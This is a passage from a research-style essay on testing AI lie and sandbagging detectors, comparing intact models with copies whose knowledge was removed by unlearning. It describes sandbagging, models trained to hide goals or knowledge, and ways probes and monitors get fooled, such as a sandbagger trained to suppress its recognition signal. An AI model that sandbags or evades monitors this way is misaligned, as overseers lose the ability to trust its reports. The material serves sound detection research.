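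The repetition arises because gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what should replace the right answer, so much of the probability ends up on a few rare or irrelevant tokens. The paper measures this by the entropy of a reply's first token, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few options. Entropy dropped sharply after both methods. A detector that computes confidence from these probabilities would therefore rate the model as almost certain about a topic it cannot answer questions on. The same distortion can make the model choose "I don't know" only because that option comes last.

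These methods also damage instruction-following. Many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested partly tracked instruction-following. Such a probe could react to this damage, and its reaction could be mistaken for a sign that it detects the model's ignorance.

RMU leaves the first-token probabilities closer to the original model's. Its main trace is in the activations, where a probe could simply learn the direction of RMU's random target. RMU also makes replies less stable. Across small changes to the format of multiple-choice questions, the rate at which the model chose "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 12.1 points, compared with 1.1 for the original model. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a sandbagging test that assumes a model that truly lacks an ability should be confused in the same way however the question is worded. An RMU model might fail that test even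 though it has lost the knowledge, because the removal method made its replies unstable.

Removal can also damage knowledge close to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, study this in image classifiers and simple mathematical models, where they can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. For gradient ascent in linear regression, they derive that

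extra error on a retained example ≈ *C* × ⟨*q*, *f*⟩²

where *f* is the feature vector of the deleted example, *q* is that of the retained one, and *C* does not depend on *q*. If both vectors have length 1, a retained example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.3. In a classifier of handwritten digits that had unlearned the digit 9, the digits with the most similar internal representations lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

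They also analyzed another method, which trains on random labels. Further training on all the retained data repaired the model's answers on that data, but not on new examples near the deleted ones, so a tester who checks only the retained data could miss the damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern in language models, where answers change most on the retained examples closest to the forget set.

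Removing one topic from a model can also damage its knowledge of others. Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity from Gemma-2-9B. He then used the model's activations at each answer option to pick the one it appeared to recognise as correct, a test on which chance accuracy is 0.25. Accuracy fell to 0.34 in cybersecurity, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. The loss was largest in cybersecurity, and Dingeto describes it as specific to that topic, but chemistry lost about half of its margin over chance. A tester who used those chemistry questions as examples of intact knowledge would probably mislabel some of them.

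### Recognising an edited model

Removing knowledge can leave traces strong enough to identify an unlearned model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original models from their unlearned versions, using either the text of the models' replies or their activations just before the next-word scores are computed. The classifiers could exceed 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the removed topic, and larger unlearned models were easier to identify.

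Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the paper, reports that a classifier using text alone detected NPO with 99–100% accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. RMU was harder to detect from text. On general-knowledge questions, the text classifier's accuracy was 54% on Zephyr, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 96% on the 34-billion-parameter Yi model. Classifiers using activations generally detected RMU with over 90% accuracy on all four models tested.

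The mix of training questions made a large difference. The next table gives the text classifier's accuracy in identifying an RMU-unlearned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Questions used to train the classifier | Tested on the removed topic | Tested on general knowledge | Tested on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed topic and general knowledge | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Removed topic only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |

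The classifier in the second row learned traces that appear almost only on the removed topic. An honesty detector trained on the same kind of questions could learn such traces too. If the detector then treated the two models alike on unrelated questions, a tester might wrongly conclude that it was not detecting the edit.

The removal method can also affect which layer shows the traces. Chen and colleagues found that in the Yi model, NPO shifts the activations along their main direction of variation at the final layer, while the shift from RMU appears at an earlier layer. A probe that reads only one layer may therefore detect one method's traces and miss another's.

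Smaller removals may be harder to see in a model's replies. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, removed single facts from Llama-2-7B and tried to identify which fact was missing. In the version of the paper titled *FUMA*, GPT-4 read the model's answers to five questions, one of them about the removed fact, and picked out that question 22.5% of the time (chance is 20%). But GPT-4 was not trained for this task, unlike Chen and colleagues' classifiers, so a trained classifier might have done better.

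Gradients, which indicate how a training step on a question would change the weights, identified the removed fact far more reliably. The best method compared gradients inside the small adapter used for unlearning with gradients elsewhere, and it picked the right question 99% of the time. Using only the gradients outside the adapter reduced this to 33%. Honesty detectors usually use text or activations, so these traces are less of a threat to them, but they show that a model can answer normally and still contain a precise record of what was removed.

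Fine-tuning for other purposes has similar effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces after training on narrow tasks. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues found that sandbagging probes trained against an unedited base model also flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models.

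### A lie detector that learned model identity

This can badly distort a result. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lie detectors could catch sandbagging. The detectors were probes trained on embeddings of deceptive and honest text, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. They caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the evaluation mixed replies from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the researchers held the model constant.

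A drop in this figure could just mean that the threshold for flagging a reply no longer suited the data. But the probes also distinguished between models with high accuracy when all the replies were honest. With no deception to detect, they must have been responding to differences between the models.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model the developer trusts rates how suspicious another model's outputs are. The ratings partly tracked whether an answer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.66. An unlearned model gives many wrong answers without deceiving anyone, so such a monitor would probably raise false alarms on it.

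An alternative method, which checks whether a model's replies stay consistent across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging and flagged 5% of honest cases. This suggests that sandbagging has detectable effects, although instability in an unlearned model could cause errors in this method too. Lin and colleagues recommend that future studies compare deceptive and honest replies from the same model, control for whether the answers are correct, and check that a detector finds no difference between honest models.

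### The same confound with an intact and an unlearned model

The recommendation to use a single model is hard to follow here, because the twin design puts the knowledge in one model and the ignorance in the other. Suppose a tester instructs an intact model to deny knowing the answers to cybersecurity questions, then puts the same questions to a copy that has unlearned cybersecurity. Both reply "I do not know the answer." As a simplification, write the detector's average score as

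average score = *aK* + *bE* + *cT*

Here *K* is 1 if the model is concealing an answer it knows, *E* is 1 if the model has undergone any unlearning, and *T* is 1 if the question is on the topic removed from that model. Each is otherwise 0. The tester wants to measure *a*, the detector's response to concealed knowledge. Its response to traces that appear on every question is *b*, and its response to traces that appear only on the removed topic is *c*.

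The intact model scores *a* on average and the unlearned one scores *b* + *c*, so the gap between them is *a* − *b* − *c*. A detector that responds only to concealment (*a* = 1, *b* = *c* = 0) and one that ignores concealment but gives edited models lower scores (*a* = 0, *b* = −1, *c* = 0) both produce a gap of 1, so the test cannot distinguish them.

Traces can also make a good detector look useless. If *a* = 1 but scrambled activations resemble deception, so that *c* = 1, the gap is zero. The tester would then report that the detector flags ignorance as concealment, even though it might not flag a model that never learned the topic.

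Lin and colleagues' honest comparison is easy to apply here. The tester asks both models questions that both can answer, lets them answer honestly, and compares the scores. Any gap is an estimate of *b*. But this check gives no information about *c*, and Llama's results above suggest that *c* can be large when *b* is close to zero.

### Controls

The table lists controls that can separate these quantities, what each one rules out, and whether researchers have used it. "Proposal" means that none of the works discussed here has used the control to test an honesty detector on models with removed knowledge.

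| Control | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The same removal on an unrelated topic | Traces that appear on every question | Proposal |
| Removed and retained questions in one model | Differences between models | Used by Dingeto |
| Several removal methods, with testing on one left out | Traces specific to one method | Proposal; Dingeto used two methods but left none out |
| Different amounts removed | Traces that grow with the size of the removal | Proposal; Deepak and colleagues used it to study traces |
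| Re-teaching the removed facts | Traces that survive the re-teaching | Proposal; Deeb and Roger used retraining to test removal |
| A twin that never learned the facts | All removal traces | Proposal; Maini and colleagues used such a model to judge unlearning |

For the first control, the tester could use the same method to unlearn Harry Potter from another copy of the model, then instruct that copy to deny knowing the cybersecurity answers. This copy has been edited but still has the cybersecurity knowledge, so its score is *a* + *b*. Subtracting the score of the copy that had cybersecurity removed cancels the general traces and leaves *a* − *c*. *PreUnlearn* (2026) applies one unlearning method to different subject areas and measures the damage to the removed material, to closely related passages and to distant subjects. A tester could use the same measurements to check that the unrelated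 topic is distant enough from cybersecurity.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) applies a related design to lies, comparing a model that knows the truth and lies when it sees a trigger with one trained on the same wrong answers without any honest training. Both models have had extra training and give the same wrong output. The activations of the model that knew the truth had 2.1 to 2.3 times the rank (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) of the other model's. But that model had also learned two behaviours and when to switch between them, which could account for some of the difference. Matching works best when the two models share every irrelevant trait, as with the "distractor behaviours" that the UK's AI Security Institute could give to both sandbagging models and decoys in an auditing game.

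Comparing questions within one model avoids differences between models, but the questions may then differ in topic. If every question about removed knowledge concerns cybersecurity, a detector can score well by recognising the topic. The tester can measure this effect by running the same comparison in the intact model, where the topics differ in the same way but no knowledge has been removed. Like the unrelated-topic control, this does not rule out traces confined to the removed topic.

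Testing a detector on a removal method left out of its training helps because the methods leave very different traces. A detector that has learned to recognise NPO's peaked probabilities should gain little from them on an RMU model. It could still pass this test by relying on traces that all the methods share, such as damage to neighbouring facts. Some traces also seem to be widely shared between models. Chen and colleagues report that classifiers trained on one RMU-unlearned model often worked on others, though according to Papernotes those trained on Llama transferred poorly.

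Varying the number of facts removed gives a different kind of evidence. Once a fact is gone, removing twenty others should leave the detector's score on that one question about the same, but the traces of removal grow. In *FUMA*, the removed question's lead over the runner-up on the best gradient measure rose about twentyfold when the number of facts removed on the same topic increased from one to twenty. A detector whose score changes with the number of facts removed is probably responding to traces, unless the model could have inferred the first fact from the others. In that case, removing the others does reduce what the model knows about the first.

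The tester can also work in the other direction, by training the unlearned model on the removed facts, instructing it to deny knowing them, and running the detector again. If the detector responds to knowledge, its score should rise to about the level of the intact model. But retraining can also reverse the edit, so that its traces disappear as the knowledge returns. The tester could check for this with a classifier like Chen and colleagues', and rely on the result only if the classifier still identifies the retrained model as edited.

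Only a twin that never learned the topic avoids removal traces altogether. In the formula, its score is zero and the gap to the intact model is exactly *a*, apart from any effect of their separate training. The tester could also run RMU or NPO for cybersecurity on a copy of this twin, which none of the works discussed here has tried. Both versions would be ignorant of the topic, but only the copy would have gone through removal, so any difference in their scores would directly measure *b* + *c*. This would take little extra work for anyone who already had the twin.

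### How removed knowledge compares with ordinary ignorance

Even with perfect controls, the results might not apply to unedited models. Ordinary ignorance depends heavily on how often each fact appeared in training and doesn't follow topic boundaries, so a model may know one event in a ruler's life and not another. It is also often partial, because many facts in a model's training data must lie along the gradual learning curve that Gaber and colleagues measured.

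A deprived model's gaps differ from those of an ordinary model. It may lack the basics of cybersecurity but retain obscure details of chemistry. Because the intact twin must have learned the missing facts, they tend to be ones that its training data covered well, whereas the facts an unedited model lacks tend to be rare. The names in a question may still be familiar to an unlearned model, while an ordinary model that can't answer may never have encountered them in training. A detector that treats unfamiliar names as a sign of ignorance could therefore do badly on the unlearned model and well on the ordinary one.

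Dingeto's experiments most closely compare removed knowledge with ordinary ignorance. After he used RMU on Gemma, recognition was 0.39 for the removed answers and 0.35 for answers the model had never known. In the run that removed only cybersecurity knowledge, it was 0.34 for removed answers and 0.42 for unknown ones. Both differences are within the margin of error, so on this measure removed knowledge looks much like knowledge the model never had.

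This is encouraging, but the measure is narrow. Dingeto notes that his method cannot distinguish erased facts from facts never learned because it gives no signal for either, though other detectors might distinguish them. The model also scored above the 0.25 expected from guessing on his unknown questions. These include any question it got wrong under at least one ordering of the options, so it probably had partial knowledge of some of them. Clean removal leaves few such cases, which are likely to be the hardest for a detector.

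The absence of half-known facts can inflate a detector's score. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 when distinguishing concealed knowledge from complete ignorance, but only 0.70 when distinguishing it from half-known facts. If 40% of the facts counted as unknown in an unedited model are half-known, the detector's AUROC on that model is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. A test on a deprived model alone would give 0.95, because that model has no half-known facts.

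A tester could narrow the gap by removing facts scattered across many subjects, as Deeb and Roger did with the dates of unrelated events, or by training models on invented facts with different numbers of exposures, including too few to learn them reliably. The tester could also run the detector on questions that the intact model fails even when it has every reason to try. It is less certain that the model doesn't know these answers, because the only evidence is its behaviour, but this is the kind of ignorance found in actual use. If the false-alarm rate on these questions is much higher than on the deprived twin, the tester should not apply the twin's rate to unedited models.

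## Testing lie detectors with models that do not know

A tester tells a model and a copy whose cybersecurity knowledge has been removed to deny knowing anything about cybersecurity, then asks both which method cracks passwords quickly. Both reply "I do not know the answer." The reply is false for the original model and true for the copy, but the transcripts are identical, so a detector that uses only the transcript has an AUROC of 0.5. If the tester has ruled out traces of the removal, a higher score most likely reflects the difference in what the models know.

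Both models need the same instruction. If only the intact model received it, a probe could score well by reacting to the instruction rather than to the lie. If both receive it, such a probe also flags the twin's true denial, which the tester can count as a false alarm. von Klinski and colleagues designed three tests of whether a probe confuses lying with something else, and every earlier probe they tried failed at least one. The twin comparison would be another such test.

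### The questions have to match too

Lie detectors can score above chance on identical replies if the questions differ. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a 2026 lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest, asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. The team kept 60 questions that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then attached the same apology for not knowing to all 120. The apology was false for the first 60 and true for the other 60, and three judge models distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

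The label was partly predictable from the questions themselves. Language models learn from overlapping text, so different models can often answer the same questions. Checking whether a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, got the trivia question right predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82.

A judge that works this way estimates how widely known the answer is. That estimate is useless for a deprived twin, which lacks even well-known facts on the removed topic. The judge would score the twin's true denial as high as the intact model's false one, so it would raise a false alarm for every lie it caught. EleutherAI acknowledges that the shortcut can fail if someone has erased the information from the suspect model.

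Al Zami and colleagues had a similar difficulty with probes, because the identically worded denials in Liars' Bench answer different questions. They tried to isolate knowledge by writing the same denial into the model's reply after each of their 60 easy and 60 unanswerable questions. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "knowledge direction" and compared its AUROC with those of 1,000 random directions on the same replies. The knowledge direction separated false denials from identically worded true ones on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The direction may partly reflect the kind of question, because easy and unanswerable questions look different, a problem that twins avoid by answering the same question.

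The published result closest to a twin comparison concerns goals instead of facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. They removed the chain of thought so that the transcripts had the same structure, then applied a probe, a small transformer that reads activations across several layers and many words. The probe's AUROC was 0.995. At a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

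The two organisms were trained differently, so the probes could have picked up on which model they were reading. But the probes also distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which a constant difference between models cannot explain. This is good evidence that a probe can distinguish a true denial from a false one when the wording is the same. Facts may be harder, because researchers deliberately trained the goal into the model, and it may be much easier to detect than one fact among millions from pretraining.

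### What each twin contributes

When the copy of the model with the knowledge removed denies knowing something, the denial is true, so the share of these denials that the detector flags is its false-alarm rate. Measuring a low rate takes many questions. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of true denials, a test with 100 of them will show no false alarms about 37% of the time. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 true denials without a false alarm. Three hundred questions on one topic may provide weaker evidence than 300 independent ones, because a detector that wrongly flags one denial may also wrongly flag many of the others.

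The possible lies come from the intact twin, the copy that keeps the knowledge, and removing knowledge from the other copy does not help show that they are lies. The tester still has to show that the intact model knows the answer and then denies it. Even then, the model may not believe its denial is false when it makes it.

The tester also has to choose between writing the denial into both models' replies, as Al Zami and colleagues did, and letting both models answer freely, then keeping only the questions on which they write the same sentence. Writing the denial in guarantees that the words match, but a model that did not produce the words itself may not be in the state that accompanies lying. Keeping only matching free answers leaves fewer cases, and they may be unrepresentative.

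Some models produce falsehoods that no researcher planned. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses two Qwen3 models as a source of such falsehoods. On 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the models often give false answers but sometimes correct ones, so they have at least some of the knowledge. When the researchers showed a model its own reply as if another model had written it, it judged the reply's accuracy almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did.

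But their labels record whether a reply is accurate, so a good fact-checker would pass this test without detecting any lies. The evidence that the models knew the facts is also incomplete. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the reference facts, and training it to be honest on unrelated subjects raised this to 73%. It clearly knew much more than it said, but this method gives no evidence that it knew the remaining 27%.

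A version of Qwen with the same censorship training but without the censored facts would repeat the official claims without lying. A fact-checker would flag both this version and the original, while a lie detector should flag only the original. Outside researchers cannot filter Qwen's training data and retrain it from scratch, so they would have to remove the facts by unlearning.

### The Concealed Information Test in people

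Psychologists who study lie detection in people also lack reliable labels, so they have long controlled who knows what in their experiments. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner asks multiple-choice questions about details that only someone involved in a crime should recognise. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* gives the example of an envelope stolen from an office. The suspect sees pictures of a pencil sharpener, an envelope, a highlighter, a stapler and a roll of tape while instruments record bodily responses. The thief should respond more strongly to the envelope than to the other items, while an innocent person has no reason to.

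*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes an early experiment by David Lykken in which some participants committed mock crimes and others did not. Using only skin conductance, the test identified 88% of the guilty participants and misclassified none of the innocent ones. Because the experiment determined who was guilty, the labels did not depend on the test or on confessions. *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) still uses this design. The researchers told only some of their 81 participants the location of a planned terrorist attack, then moved a dot across a map. As the dot passed the target, breathing and skin conductance changed only in the participants who knew the location.

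If each question has five options, an innocent person who knows nothing will respond most strongly to the critical one about a fifth of the time. The chance of this happening on six questions in a row is about 1 in 15,600. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* reports that, across a large set of studies, the test detected 83% of people with the knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those without it.

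The test missed more guilty suspects in real investigations. In two studies of Israeli police cases, it missed 42% and 20% of them, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 5%. Ben-Shakhar thinks the misses may be because the police used only about two questions per suspect. He also notes that field studies usually lack a ground truth, and that a confession is a poor substitute because it may depend on the test's outcome.

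People also forget details of a crime. One or two weeks after a mock crime, participants still reacted to central details, such as the weapon, but no longer reacted to some peripheral ones, such as a picture on the wall. Innocent people can also learn details from the news or the police and then react as if guilty. Similarly, an intact model may never have learned a fact in its training data, and a deprived model may have learned the fact from documents that the filter missed.

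The test detects recognition, not lying. Ben-Shakhar stresses that someone may recognise a detail for innocent reasons, so proving guilt requires further evidence.

### Reading recognition from activations

Dingeto applies the same idea to language models. His method, Probe of Internal Recognition, presents a question with its answer options and reads the model's activations at the last token of each option. He first takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes a direction from them:

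*w* = average over known questions of (*x* at the correct option − average *x* at the wrong options)

Here *x* is the activation vector at one layer. For a new question, each option gets the score *r* = ⟨*x*, *w*⟩, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. A direction computed from as few as ten known questions finds the concealed answer 82% of the time.

The detector then compares the recognised option with the model's actual answer:

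*D* = (highest option score) − (score of the option the model chose)

This is the *divergence score*, *D*. For example, the scores in the question about cracking passwords might be 0.1 for brute force, 0.2 for a dictionary attack, 0.9 for a rainbow table and 0 for random guessing. *D* is then 0.8 if the model answers "brute force" and zero if it answers "rainbow table". A model that has no knowledge of any of the options might score them all between 0.1 and 0.2, in which case *D* cannot exceed 0.1 whatever it answers.

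To test this, Dingeto sorts the questions by behaviour. A question is *known* if the model, before any sandbagging training or unlearning, answers it correctly under every ordering of the options. A case is *concealed* if the question is known but the model under test gets it wrong, and *unknown* if the question is not known. Known questions that the model under test still answers correctly belong to neither group. The detector's AUROC is the probability that a concealed case has a higher *D* than an unknown one. The concealed label requires no evidence of intent, so, like the test in people, the method can show that a model recognises the right answer but not that its wrong answer is a lie.

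The table gives the share of questions on which the method picked out the correct answer. Chance is 0.25.

| Model | Treatment | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five families | Prompt to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Training to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Password lock | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Circuit breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
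| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | RMU | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | NPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

RMU lowered recognition in Gemma from 0.85 almost to the level for questions whose answers the model had never known. The results on the password-locked and circuit-broken models are more convincing than a success on Dingeto's own sandbagger alone, because other researchers built those models. A tester could also easily choose the wrong negative example. Anyone who used the circuit-broken model as an example of ignorance would have mislabelled most of its denials.

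Dingeto checked that the method was not just reading the model's output. With only two options, a probe can detect which one the model is about to give and choose the other. Such a probe scored 0.985, but fell to chance when he trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The four-option method still worked under this test. He also added the direction *w* to Gemma's activations at a wrong option, and the model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the direction influences the answer somewhat, but usually doesn't determine it.

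His detector results are more modest. The next table gives the AUROC for separating concealed cases from unknown ones. "Outputs" is a detector that uses the model's answer probabilities and other visible behaviour.

| Model | *D* | Text only | Outputs | *D* and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sandbagger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not tested |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
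| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

On the circuit-broken model, the output-based detector does as well as the activation-based one. Both models from outside researchers give their wrong answers with low confidence, which can be measured from their outputs. Using activations helps more when a model hides an answer confidently. In a separate comparison with honest answers to the same questions, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's confidence in its wrong answers rose, while the activation-based detector's AUROC stayed near 0.95.

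In the table, the concealed and unknown cases use different questions. The text-only figures, which reach 0.660, show that the label can be partly predicted from the wording alone. If the tester used twins and kept only the questions on which both choose the same wrong option, the text-only figure would have to be 0.5, and any detector score above that would come from the models.

A plain "I don't know" needs a different score because *D* requires the model to have chosen an option. For open-ended questions, Dingeto samples candidate answers from the model and uses the highest recognition score among them alone. On trivia questions, this reached an AUROC of 0.776 for a model trained to sandbag. The same score could be applied to the twins' denials and should be high for the intact model and low for the deprived one.

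The method would also suit a separately trained twin. The twin may need its own direction, but a few known questions on other subjects should be enough to compute one. In Dingeto's tests, directions transferred between question sets with little loss.

### What a silent readout means

Low recognition after RMU could mean that the fact is gone or that the probe can no longer detect it. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and accepts that light fine-tuning might still restore it. Deeb and Roger found that retraining on other removed facts restored most of the accuracy that RMU had removed, although they used a different model. The fact may therefore still be in Gemma's weights even though the probe does not detect it.

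RMU could produce this lack of signal without erasing the knowledge. If all activations on the removed topic end up near the same target, the contrast between options disappears, even if the fact is still stored somewhere in the model. A general breakdown of the readout is less likely, because a positive control still reached 0.751 in a stricter reanalysis, where recognition was 0.300 for the removed answers and 0.339 for unknown ones.

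A readout that detects no recognition does not show that a model is unable to answer. Dingeto trained a sandbagging model to suppress the recognition signal whenever its trigger was absent. With the trigger, the model answered 71.4% of questions correctly. Without it, accuracy was 11%, well below chance, so the model must still have been computing which answer to avoid. Yet recognition without the trigger was 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31, and more complex probes did no better. Dingeto had earlier reported that a fixed direction could still detect recognition despite this training, but he retracted the claim when the result disappeared on questions he had not used to compute the direction.

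A model that cannot retrieve a fact may be honest when it denies knowing it, even if the fact is still in its weights. But to verify unlearning, a tester needs to know whether the fact is still there, and a readout that detects nothing does not prove that it is gone. The tester also cannot use the readout to confirm that a copy of the model lacks the fact and then use that copy to evaluate the readout, because the test would be circular.

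To help separate the explanations, the tester could retrain a copy of the unlearned Gemma on some of the removed facts, then run the readout on the others. If recognition returned to about 0.85, the earlier null result came from blocked access. A matched model that never learned the topic should stay near the baseline after the same retraining. If the unlearned model also stayed near the baseline, that would be much stronger evidence of erasure than the null result alone.

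The evidence for erasure is also weak. The most topic-specific result comes from a single RMU run. In Zephyr-7B models that other researchers had unlearned, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and to 0.51 with NPO, which left many answers readable. Dingeto adds that these models lost more knowledge than intended. His method cannot distinguish erased facts from facts the model never learned.

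### Detectors that look for lying itself

Cooney and colleagues tested four general-purpose lie detectors. The *Apollo probe* is trained on activations under honest and deceptive instructions, and averages its score over a reply. The *Did-You-Lie probe* asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations when the model answers yes or no. The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation and looks for a pattern in the answer probabilities. The fourth detector is a judge model that reads the full transcript, including the chain of thought.

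The researchers first told 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia the models knew. They then used their 13 model organisms, which they had trained to deny a hidden belief. The table gives the median balanced accuracy on the prompted lies and the accuracy on the trained ones.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
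| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 | 0.82 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. On trained lies, only the judge still did well, and it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed. The judge has little evidence to use without a chain of thought, and its accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on prompted lies from four models that write no reasoning before they answer, including Llama-3.3-70B.

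To find out why the other detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues took the instructions they had used to create one of the organisms, which hides its knowledge of the user's gender, and gave them to an ordinary model. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure on the trained one. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier stayed at chance on the prompted version too, so they apparently cannot detect this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it.

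A poor threshold explains part of the Apollo probe's result. Its AUROC on the trained organisms was 0.75, well above chance, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, which may have little in common with denials of knowledge. A deprived twin would provide a better reference, since the tester could set the threshold on some of its true denials and test it on the rest. A better threshold probably wouldn't fix the detectors on its own. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

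In a test of the Did-You-Lie probe, the intact model and its deprived twin would both reply that they don't know and then that they didn't lie. Both replies would be false from the intact model and true from the twin. If the probe flagged both models, it would probably be reacting to the instruction to deny or to the accusation in the follow-up question. The unrelated-questions classifier needs the same check, because an instruction to deceive could change the answers to its 50 questions even when the model has no knowledge to hide.

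Cooney and colleagues' dataset partly makes this comparison. They ask the gender organisms whether they know the user's gender, and for honest denials they ask about things such as age or hair colour. The false and honest denials therefore match but answer different questions. The model from which they trained the organism could serve as a deprived twin, since nobody has taught it the user's gender and its denial would be true. A second organism that hides the user's hair colour would be better still, because each organism would then lie on one question and tell the truth on the other, and both would have had similar training.

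A twin adds less to tests of the chain-of-thought judge. An intact model may state the answer in its reasoning and then deny it in its reply, while a deprived twin cannot write down what it doesn't know, so the judge should easily tell them apart. The twin becomes useful once the tester hides the reasoning, because the judge can then call a denial a lie only by relying on assumptions about what models usually know.

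Hopkins and colleagues had a similar problem when they fine-tuned models to recognise lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. One exception was a detector trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII text, which also worked on the chess puzzles. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned what each setting looks like, so that a sandbagging detector flags any denial of ability. A deprived twin would test this directly, because its denials are true and such a detector would flag them all.

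### When the auditor does not know the topic

All of these tests assume that the auditor knows what to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) test whether a model that feigns ignorance of one topic shows signs of the deception elsewhere. They made models hide their knowledge of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user gives a password. Some models got this instruction in the prompt, and others were fine-tuned with methods borrowed from unlearning. The researchers then asked the models for short stories on unrelated themes and trained a small language model to distinguish these stories from the original models' stories.

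The classifier recognised models fine-tuned to hide knowledge with 98% accuracy, even though its training data came from other models and other hidden topics. On models prompted to hide knowledge, its accuracy was 63%, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning made the stories more repetitive and less fluent, while the prompt left the writing largely intact. Ten graduate students scored 64% on the prompted models, about the same as the classifier, but only 70% on the fine-tuned ones.

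Prompted hiding of knowledge was harder to detect in larger models. Ashok and colleagues trained classifiers to detect it in stories from Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, testing each classifier on the same model it was trained on. Every classifier performed at chance, giving the same verdict on every story, and a larger classifier did no better. Within the Qwen3 family, detection of prompted hiding became less accurate as the models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while fine-tuned hiding remained easy to detect at every size. The failure on the largest models was therefore shown only for prompted hiding, and fine-tuned hiding remains untested at that scale.

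All the honest stories came from the original models, which know the hidden topic and would discuss it if asked, so the experiment included no model that lacked the knowledge. The 98% is therefore evidence that the classifier can recognise the effects of fine-tuning, which may have little to do with hidden knowledge. A tester could check this by taking a twin model that lacks the knowledge and giving it the same training to refuse questions on the topic. The tester would have to leave out the examples that contain the password, because they include the correct answers and would teach the twin the missing knowledge. The intact model should also go through this reduced training, so that the two differ only in knowledge.

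The prompted version is simpler to check. Researchers can give the model whose knowledge of athletes was removed the same instruction to keep quiet about them. If a classifier flags this model's stories as often as the intact model's, the classifier is detecting the instruction.

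## Testing calibration and admissions of ignorance

The usual measure of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and takes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence. It gets 48 of the first group right (80%) and 22 of the second (55%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

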